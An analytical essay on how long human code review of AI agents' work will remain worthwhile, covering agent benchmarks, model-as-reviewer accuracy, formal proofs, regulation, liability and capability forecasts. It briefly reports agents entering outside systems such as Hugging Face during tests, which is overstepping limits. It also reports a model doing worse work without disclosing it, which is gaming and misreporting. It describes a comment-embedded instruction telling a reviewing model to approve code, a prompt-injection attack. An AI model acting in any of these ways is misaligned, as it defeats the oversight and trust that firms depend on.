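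In a staged release, the firm gives the new version to a small share of customers, watches measures such as error rates and sales, and restores the old version if they get worse. This can catch faults that nobody predicted. If a bug affects one order in 500, a first stage of 1,000 orders has an 86% chance of including at least one affected order. Somebody or something still has to notice the bug, and these measures could miss one that charges shipping twice, because it would cause no errors and would slightly raise revenue. Restoring the old version also doesn't refund customers or recover deleted data.

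Even so, staged release makes human review less valuable by limiting the damage a fault can do. Suppose staged release catches half of all faults when only 5% of customers have the new version. The average loss from a fault that reached customers would fall from $5,000 to about $2,600, and human review would stop paying for itself at a 91.8% success rate instead of 95.8%.

### Agents building on their own mistakes

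Most benchmarks give an agent one task on code that people wrote. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when each request builds on the last and nobody checks the work. They made 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Models wrote the specifications from tests that the original developers had added, which the agents never saw.

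In the first of the experiment's five settings, the agent worked through a whole chain on its own code. It began each request in a fresh conversation, without being told whether the previous request had succeeded. The ten models completed an average of 51% of chains, meaning the final code passed every hidden test. Only 39% of attempts also had every request succeed the first time without breaking anything that had worked before.

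| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains completed | Chains with no failure along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 67% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 53% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | 74% | 51% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 69% | 44% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 39% | 28% |

The models completed about 95% of individual requests on code that had passed its tests. Multiplying the success rate over successive requests explains much of the drop. An agent that fails 4.6% of requests completes 20 in a row without a failure in 39% of attempts. To do so in 95% of attempts, it could fail only about one request in 400.

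Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents write code that is hard to build on. In the second setting, they gave agents the same request on two versions of the earlier code, one written by the developers and one by the agent, both of which had passed all their tests. Success rates differed by only about one percentage point on average, so agent-written code that had passed its tests was nearly as good a base as human code.

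In the third setting, agents started the next request with an unnoticed failure still in the code, and they then failed about twice as often. This was partly because hard requests tend to come together, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than they did on the developers' code. Agents seldom fixed the original mistake later, so mistakes accumulated. Agents most often failed by breaking something unrelated to the request.

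The fourth setting added an outside check. After each failure, the agent was told only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair its work. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Once the agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than usual. But the repairs also broke working features in an extra 3–9% of chains. For the two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested with repeated messages, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling it three times only that verification had failed.

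This suggests that a person could help with less effort than reading code takes. An engineer could place a few test orders in the online shop before asking for the next feature, and tell the agent if something looks wrong. She would catch fewer mistakes than the hidden tests did, so the gain would probably be smaller. False alarms wouldn't matter much, since rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points.

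The 51% figure may be too pessimistic for a well-run team. The developers' tests for earlier requests stayed hidden throughout the chain, but a real team would normally keep them in the project and run them after every change. That would expose many of the features that agents broke. On the other hand, many of the projects were small, and real requests are often vaguer than these specifications.

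### A second model as reviewer

In the fifth setting, each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request on another attempt. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

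Such a reviewer adds little. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A lenient reviewer with 53% accuracy might reject 12 of the faulty changes and 54 of the good ones. Of the 934 that remain, 88 are faulty, so the failure rate falls only from 10% to 9.4%. The earlier break-even example assumed that a checker catches 60% of failures, which looks much too high for mistakes like these.

The mistakes were hard cases because each had already got past the agent that wrote it, but those are the ones a reviewer has to catch. A more serious limitation is that no people reviewed the same code, so the experiment can't show that an engineer would have done better. It is still strong evidence against relying on one model to approve another's work.

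To catch defects that one reviewing agent misses, Monperrus proposes using several agents, preferably based on different models, and requiring them to agree. This works well only if the agents miss different defects. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of defects. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 16% and five miss 1%. But if no model can detect 30% of defects, and each reviewer misses one in seven of the rest, then each still misses 40% on its own, while two together miss 31% and five miss 30%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would never bring the share of missed defects below 30%.

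Cuadron and Gupta found signs that models from different companies struggle with the same work. All ten models failed the same 16% of chains, about 45, on the first attempt. If their failures had been unrelated, the expected number of such chains would have been less than one. Some of those chains may have contained hard or unclear requests that people would fail too. Still, a firm that buys a reviewer from a different vendor probably gains less independence than it would expect.

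Using different kinds of evidence seems more promising than adding models. If every model misreads the specification in the same way, a staged release can still expose the fault, because customers react to what the software does. For a high-risk change, *Beyond Code Generation* recommends combining static analysis, security checks, tests written by agents and people, review by the team that owns the code, and a staged release. A reviewing model that has read the shop's customer complaints may also catch more than a different model that reads only the code.

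Shared weaknesses matter even more if someone is trying to exploit them. An attacker can hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing model to approve the change. A human reviewer would find such a comment suspicious, while several reviewers based on one model might all obey it. Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists against such attacks. Models' reports about their own work also deserve some distrust, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

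### What a proof guarantees

Formal proof can cover every allowed input, whereas tests cover only a sample. Someone first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker, a fairly small program, verifies each step.

The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that language models suit writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

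Such proofs used to be too expensive for nearly all software because they took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. The two companies started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude then had to prove that the program would end normally on any input under 64 megabytes, not just those the fuzz tests had tried.

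Claude proved in a few weeks that 239 fuzz-test entry points cannot crash, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). By the figures in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

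If the checker works, a person has to read only the statement being proved, not 180 million lines. In this project, that statement was much the same for every library, which helps explain how the method could cover so many. It is also fairly weak, because software that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. The online shop's software could, for example, charge everyone twice for shipping.

The guarantee also applies only to single-threaded programs (which do one thing at a time) on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors less common than the x86 chips in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that frontier models, guided by human experts, produced a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

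Proving that software gives the right answer takes a fuller specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format, which engineers had written decades earlier. Most business software has no comparable standard, so an agent would have to write the specification as well as the proof.

Replacing the human reviewer with automated checks is risky, because a proof can be valid and still establish almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, the checker accepts a proof for a program that always returns 0, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

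In one test of an existing method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs on a set of simple coding tasks. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs came with a proof tied to a definition in a specification, and 94.7% came with no formal guarantee about their results. This comparison is partly unfair to the method, because its designers never asked the model for such guarantees. But a manager who saw "99% verified" on a report would probably think the programs worked.

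Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always ties the proof to a specification. Still, 11% to 15% of the programs it verified failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. In the earlier $5,000 example, review is worth its cost when more than 4.2% of the work is faulty, so a firm using this system would still want a reviewer.

The same problem occurs in mathematics. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October did not state the theorem the paper claimed. A checker can't detect this mismatch because it doesn't compare the formal statement with what the author meant.

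In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that as proofs get cheaper to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but they also praise AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of Anthropic's code into formal mathematics, and got 16 pull requests with fixes.

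A proof also assumes that the software beneath the program is correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language it ran on. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its verified code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but is not much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean such different things.

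For the online shop, an agent might prove that every order carries exactly one shipping charge, which would rule out the original bug. But that rule would be wrong for customers with free delivery, and perhaps for orders sent in two parcels. Testing the specification on examples of correct and incorrect bills could expose the mistake, but someone who knows what the shop has promised its customers has to supply the examples. Reading a one-line rule and checking ten bills is much quicker than reading the code, so proof could greatly reduce the reviewer's work without eliminating it.

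### Firms that already skip human review

Two companies already release many changes without a human reviewer, though there is no proof yet that automated checks can replace one. One is Meta, with its RADAR system, and the other is the company that doubled its pull requests. The engineer who submitted a change may still have read it.

The published results are good. The changes that RADAR releases have caused few incidents, and the other company saw a slightly lower share of changes reversed. But both firms probably skipped review mostly where the risk was low. Their results support dropping human review for changes that a firm can identify as safe, as Monperrus also proposes for now. They are much weaker evidence about riskier changes, such as a change to payment code in an old system.

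Requiring human review can also do serious harm by delaying fixes. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software within six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Some of the other 23,000 are probably false alarms, but attackers could exploit any real ones while they wait for review.

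A firm that skips review could find out what it is missing by having good reviewers check a small random sample of the skipped changes. By April 2026, the 802 developers at the company that doubled its pull requests were opening as many as 35,000 a month, and about 11,000 of those had no human reviewer. Auditing 1% of the unreviewed changes would take 110 reviews a month. If the auditors found no faults and had missed none, the company could conclude after the first month that fewer than 4.2% of the unreviewed changes were faulty.

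## Would law, liability and security keep a person in the loop anyway?

Even if audits showed that a firm could safely skip human review, a law, contract or insurer might still require it. Few public rules require it for ordinary commercial software. Most require evidence that the work was checked, and some explicitly accept software as the checker. Liability gives firms a stronger reason to keep a named person responsible for a system than to have someone read every pull request.

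### European law

The EU AI Act's article on human oversight covers only "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but they don't have to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exemptions for police and border control.

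The high-risk uses in *Annex III* of the European Union's AI Act include credit scoring, hiring and grading exams, but not software development. Article 14 therefore doesn't cover an agent that fixes the online shop's shipping charge. It does cover a bank's credit-scoring system, but the bank has to oversee the system's decisions about borrowers, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Some development tools could still qualify. Software that assigns reviews to engineers based on their past behaviour might come under the employment heading. AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure also count, but the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives as its example a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres, which is very different from most code that runs there.

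These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

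The EU's Cyber Resilience Act matters more to software firms because it covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The Act requires manufacturers to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of their products' security, but doesn't require a person to do the reviewing (European Union, 2024). Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. It probably doesn't cover the shop's website, since the shop doesn't sell the site as a product.

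The declaration of conformity at the end of the process has a space for a person's name, job title and signature, as shown in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*. Under the self-assessment route, the manufacturer declares on its "sole responsibility" that the product meets the requirements. An executive could lawfully sign for a product whose code nobody had read, as long as the product met those requirements.

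The Act's deadlines may even discourage human review. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026) explains. From December 2027 they must also fix vulnerabilities "without delay", which is hard if their fixes wait days for a reviewer.

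### Card payments and company accounts

If the online shop handles card data, its contracts will require it to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The standard requires a review of custom software before release, but the review can be manual, automated or both, according to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard's text.

According to WithPCI's page on requirement 6.2.3.1, a company that chooses manual review must have someone other than the author do it and must have management approve the change before release. A company that relies on automated review avoids both duties, so the requirement makes human review relatively more expensive.

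The standard's change-control rules require documented approval by "authorized parties" for every change to a live system. Firms must also separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. An assessor would probably expect a person to give the approval, but that person doesn't have to read the code. A firm might also argue that a manager can approve a class of low-risk changes in advance.

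In another area, the standard has already moved from periodic checks to automation. Until March 2025, firms could protect a public web application by having specialists review it at least once a year and after significant changes. Firms must now run an automated system that continually detects and blocks attacks.

The PCI Security Standards Council is firmer about its own assessors, who judge whether a firm complies. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) let assessors use AI but leave the final compliance decision to a human. This keeps a person in a firm's periodic assessment, which is much less work than reviewing each change.

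The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires top executives of companies listed in the United States to certify the accounts, and management to assess the controls behind them. The act doesn't mention code review, but auditors check whether a developer can put an unapproved change into accounting software, because that developer might falsify the books. Accountants call the control that prevents this "separation of duties."

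Agents complicate the rule that one person can't both write and approve a change. If an engineer tells an agent what to write and then approves its pull request, an auditor could reasonably conclude that one person controlled both steps, and a strict auditor might want a second human. An automated check that the engineer can't alter might also serve the rule's purpose, which is to prevent fraud more than bugs.

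### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

Safety standards come closest to requiring a human reviewer. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 30 of them require independence. Independence normally means someone other than the developer verifies the work, but the definition also allows a tool to do this if it achieves the equivalent of human verification.

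The developer would have to show regulators that the tool is dependable enough, which is difficult for a language model that can produce different results when it reviews the same code twice. A proof checker is a better candidate, and DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers using formal methods in place of some other verification.

For cars, ISO 26262 requires independent people to confirm the most important safety work, such as the argument that a system is safe. At the highest risk levels, they must come from outside the management of the department that produced the work. The standard therefore requires people to check this work, but not each code change.

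IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, requires manufacturers to verify each unit of higher-risk software against acceptance criteria and largely leaves the method to them. American rules used to require every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the work under review. In February 2026 they switched to the international standard ISO 13485, which calls for specialists but doesn't explicitly require that independence.

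| Rule | Does each code change need a person? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, though a person signs for the product |
| Payment-card standard | Probably to approve it, but not to read it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley audits | Often to approve changes to accounting systems |
| DO-178C | Usually, for the most critical software |
| ISO 26262 | No, but independent people confirm the main safety work |
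| IEC 62304 | No |

### Rules that projects and companies set themselves

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, has a much clearer rule. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation bars AI agents from adding that line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An agent may find a bug, write the fix and test it, but it "must never send anything itself".

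Better models wouldn't remove this requirement, which exists partly because only a human can legally certify where the code came from. Enforcement is weak, though. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel developer Sasha Levin offered to write down what maintainers had agreed on but did not commit to enforcing it. A signature also doesn't prove that the signer read the patch.

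The project has since argued about a separate tag that disclosed AI help. In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed that the tag stop naming the model, because naming it amounted to free advertising. According to the accompanying message, at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread would have removed the disclosure requirement while keeping human responsibility, and the policy published in early November has no section on disclosure. The maintainers seem to care more about having someone to answer for a patch than about knowing how that person wrote it.

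Amazon's rules are harder to establish. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from March that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. It also says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents, and attributes one to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

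There is better evidence for a broader, temporary rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice-president announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical retail systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that the measures covered about 335 systems. *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* (Particle.news) adds that two people had to review each change. That rule would apply whether or not an engineer used AI, so Amazon's denial and these reports could both be accurate. If the measures began in March and lasted 90 days, they ended in June.

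Amazon confirms that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems after a disruption to a cloud cost-tracking service in December 2025. It blames the disruption on misconfigured access permissions, not AI, but the review adds a second person whatever the cause.

Some firms require human review even though no outage prompted them to. The PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange* reports that atsec, a security company, requires its employees to manually review all AI-generated work, including code. Such policies bind only the companies that adopt them, and those companies can drop them at any time.

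### Who pays when the code fails

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe damages. If its code harms a customer, the customer will usually seek compensation from the company that sold or ran the software. That company may try to recover its losses from its AI provider, but business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. A firm that pays $24,000 a year for agents and loses $500,000 when one fails might recover less than 5% of the loss.

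Liability gives the firm a good reason to check the code, but not necessarily to have a person do it. In the earlier example, customers bore $95,000 of a $100,000 loss. If the firm had to pay all of it, review would be worth its cost until the agent's success rate reached 99.8%, rather than 95.8%. Liability can therefore prolong human review, but a reliable enough agent would still pass the higher threshold.

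If a customer has to prove negligence, a record of careful human review can also help the firm show that it took reasonable care. But what counts as reasonable depends partly on what other firms do. If automated checks become standard and catch more faults than human reviewers do, a firm that relied only on human review could look careless.

Under strict liability, the customer doesn't have to prove negligence, so a record of careful review is a weaker defense. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies strict liability to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury to people and damage to their property or personal data, but not purely financial losses, so customers who paid for shipping twice would need another basis for their claim.

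Insurance may not cover the gap. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and software firms usually insure separately against financial losses from faulty code. An insurer that covers agent-written code has reason to ask who can stop a release and how quickly the firm can reverse it. It may also ask for a human approver, partly because it can verify that a person approved a release more easily than it can verify the quality of an automated check.

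A firm might then keep an approver who catches no errors. If she spends two minutes on each of 1,000 changes a month, her time costs $48,000 a year at $120 an hour. The firm would keep her if removing her would cost it more than that in higher insurance premiums or lost contracts.

It would save more by making her responsible for the release process. Ten hours a month spent setting the rules, checking a sample of changes and investigating failures would cost $14,400 a year. Financial regulation already works somewhat like this. After TSB, a British bank, locked many customers out of their accounts during a computer migration in 2018, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They later fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier adequately, but they didn't expect him to have read the code.

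### Accountability without control

A named person may do little except absorb the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person protects the system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by taking the impact. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her job was to watch an automated system for hours and step in when it failed.

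An engineer who has to approve hundreds of agent-written changes a day would be in a similar position. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends assigning responsibility only where a person has control, and distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which a change can go ahead even if the reviewer rejects it. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* objects that the Act mandates oversight without evidence that it works. This objection goes a little far, since Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop the system and know about the tendency to over-rely on it. But a firm could give an overseer the power to stop the system without giving her time to decide when to use it.

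The objection applies much more strongly to the person approving individual changes than to an executive like Abarca. Holding a junior engineer responsible for code she has no time to read mostly protects her employer. An executive can slow releases, pay for better tests or refuse to use agents on payment code, so holding the executive responsible could improve safety even if nobody reads the pull requests.

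### After the 2026 break-ins

During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

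These events strengthen the case for limiting what agents can access and for having someone who can stop them. They do less to justify reviewing pull requests, because the agents did the damage while running, before there was finished code to approve. The suit also targets OpenAI, which built and tested the agents. A ruling against it could lead providers to impose stricter conditions on customers, but wouldn't by itself require an online shop to review its code.

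The British government has gone further in principle. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would include human oversight and independent checks. The compact isn't law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British bill. A government could keep control of AI in this sense even if firms released routine code that nobody had read.

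### How firmly the rules will hold

The AI Act shows how quickly legislators can postpone a requirement. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported the proposed delay in November 2025, and it became law eight months later. Companies had argued that they couldn't comply without clearer standards, according to a Reuters report relayed by HackerNoon's *EU's AI Omnibus*. The rules for Annex III uses were delayed by 16 months. If agents' time horizons keep growing at the pace METR recently measured, they would increase about 20-fold in that time, so the rules would first apply to far more capable systems than those available when legislators set the original date.

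Industry also influenced the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy compliance work. The change seems sensible, and it removed no human reviewer because the Act never required one. But it makes many small fixes cheaper to release, which suits firms that use agents.

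For most commercial software, competition will probably loosen human review without any change in the law. A firm can choose automated review under the payment-card standard, approve low-risk changes as a class and make one executive responsible for the process. Rivals that review everything by hand will release more slowly. Large customers such as banks can resist this by requiring a human approver in their contracts, though they will have less reason to if suppliers without one are cheaper and no less reliable. A serious failure could reverse the trend for a while, as Amazon's outages seem to have done.

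Safety-critical software will change more slowly. Aviation's software standard, DO-178B, was published in 1992, and its replacement, DO-178C, came 19 years later. Regulators can accept new methods between editions, but an aircraft maker has to persuade them first, whereas the online shop can usually stop human code review by changing a setting.

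## How long do forecasters expect the window to last?

For most commercial software, the window's length depends less on rules than on how fast agents improve and firms adapt. The boldest forecasters expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Others expect organisations to change much more slowly but give no date. Depending on the assumptions, a firm could stop needing a human reviewer for day-long coding tasks in late 2028 or not until about 2039.

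### The centaur phase in chess

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, Amodei said in February 2026 that software engineering is in a "centaur phase", in which a human and an AI together outperform either alone, but that this phase may be "very brief". He compared it to chess. Fifteen to twenty years ago, he said, a person checking an engine's moves could beat a person or an engine playing alone, but engines have since overtaken such teams.

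He has the order of events right. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the next year Kasparov played in a match between human-computer teams. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a "freestyle" tournament ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Teams still did better than engines alone at a freestyle tournament in 2014. Such events then became rare, so it's hard to say exactly when people stopped helping, but by the late 2010s a person could add little or nothing to a top engine.

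In chess, however, human help was still useful 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which doesn't suggest a very brief window. Amodei's case for a short window therefore has to depend on how fast AI is improving now.

Chess is also easier to automate than software development. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Fixing a bug in a project with good tests is somewhat similar, but deciding whether the online shop should refund customers is not.

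### Two of Amodei's predictions

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In January 2026 he said that within six to twelve months models might be doing most or all of what software engineers do, from start to finish.

The 90% prediction was clearly wrong for the industry as a whole. A year after its September 2025 deadline, agents were writing the first draft of just over 40% of GitHub pull requests. At Google, AI generated about half of new code in 2026. But Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction had already come true at Anthropic.

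Writing code is only part of an engineer's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code, but engineers still directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The January 2026 prediction covers the whole job and has a deadline of January 2027. As of early December 2026, it looks likely to be wrong, because OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. Udinmwen quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development", even though the company has good reason to promote its agents.

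### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

The main recent evidence for a short window is that AI now seems to be speeding up AI development. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

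According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3x or 3x. METR measures improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
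| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated the ability of its earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

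METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottlenecks holding back progress.

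Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

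METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, even though the company might have wanted to look impressive before its stock-market listing. METR also found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. A real speed-up therefore seems likely, but its size is much less certain than the headline suggests.

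Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

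Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' time. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the pace of progress grows with the square root of research labour. Cotra's range of a two- to threefold faster pace would then require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because discoveries also get harder to make. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

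Even a tenfold speed-up wouldn't take the researcher out of the loop. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A researcher who does ten days' work in one has less time to check each result, but her choice of what to work on matters more.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

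In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to forecast when AI will reach certain capabilities. They write for the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

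They estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its normal rate, then use several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in software speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
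| Extending Anthropic's data on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Nearly all the methods depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true speed-up were 1.3, several of these dates would move later together.

The group's forecasts also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's central forecast for an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. With his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what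 horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Their forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. But in August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer for November.

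Their definitions matter even more for the length of the window. An AI is an Automated Coder if a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone also compares AI working alone with the best human researchers working without AI. A real company can keep both humans and AI, so reaching either milestone would not by itself end the window. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov was a similar milestone, and people went on improving engines' play for many years afterwards.

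The gap could be much shorter in software, because AI that can do research could also improve itself. Still, a forecast that AI will beat unaided humans in 2027 doesn't imply that humans will stop contributing anything that year.

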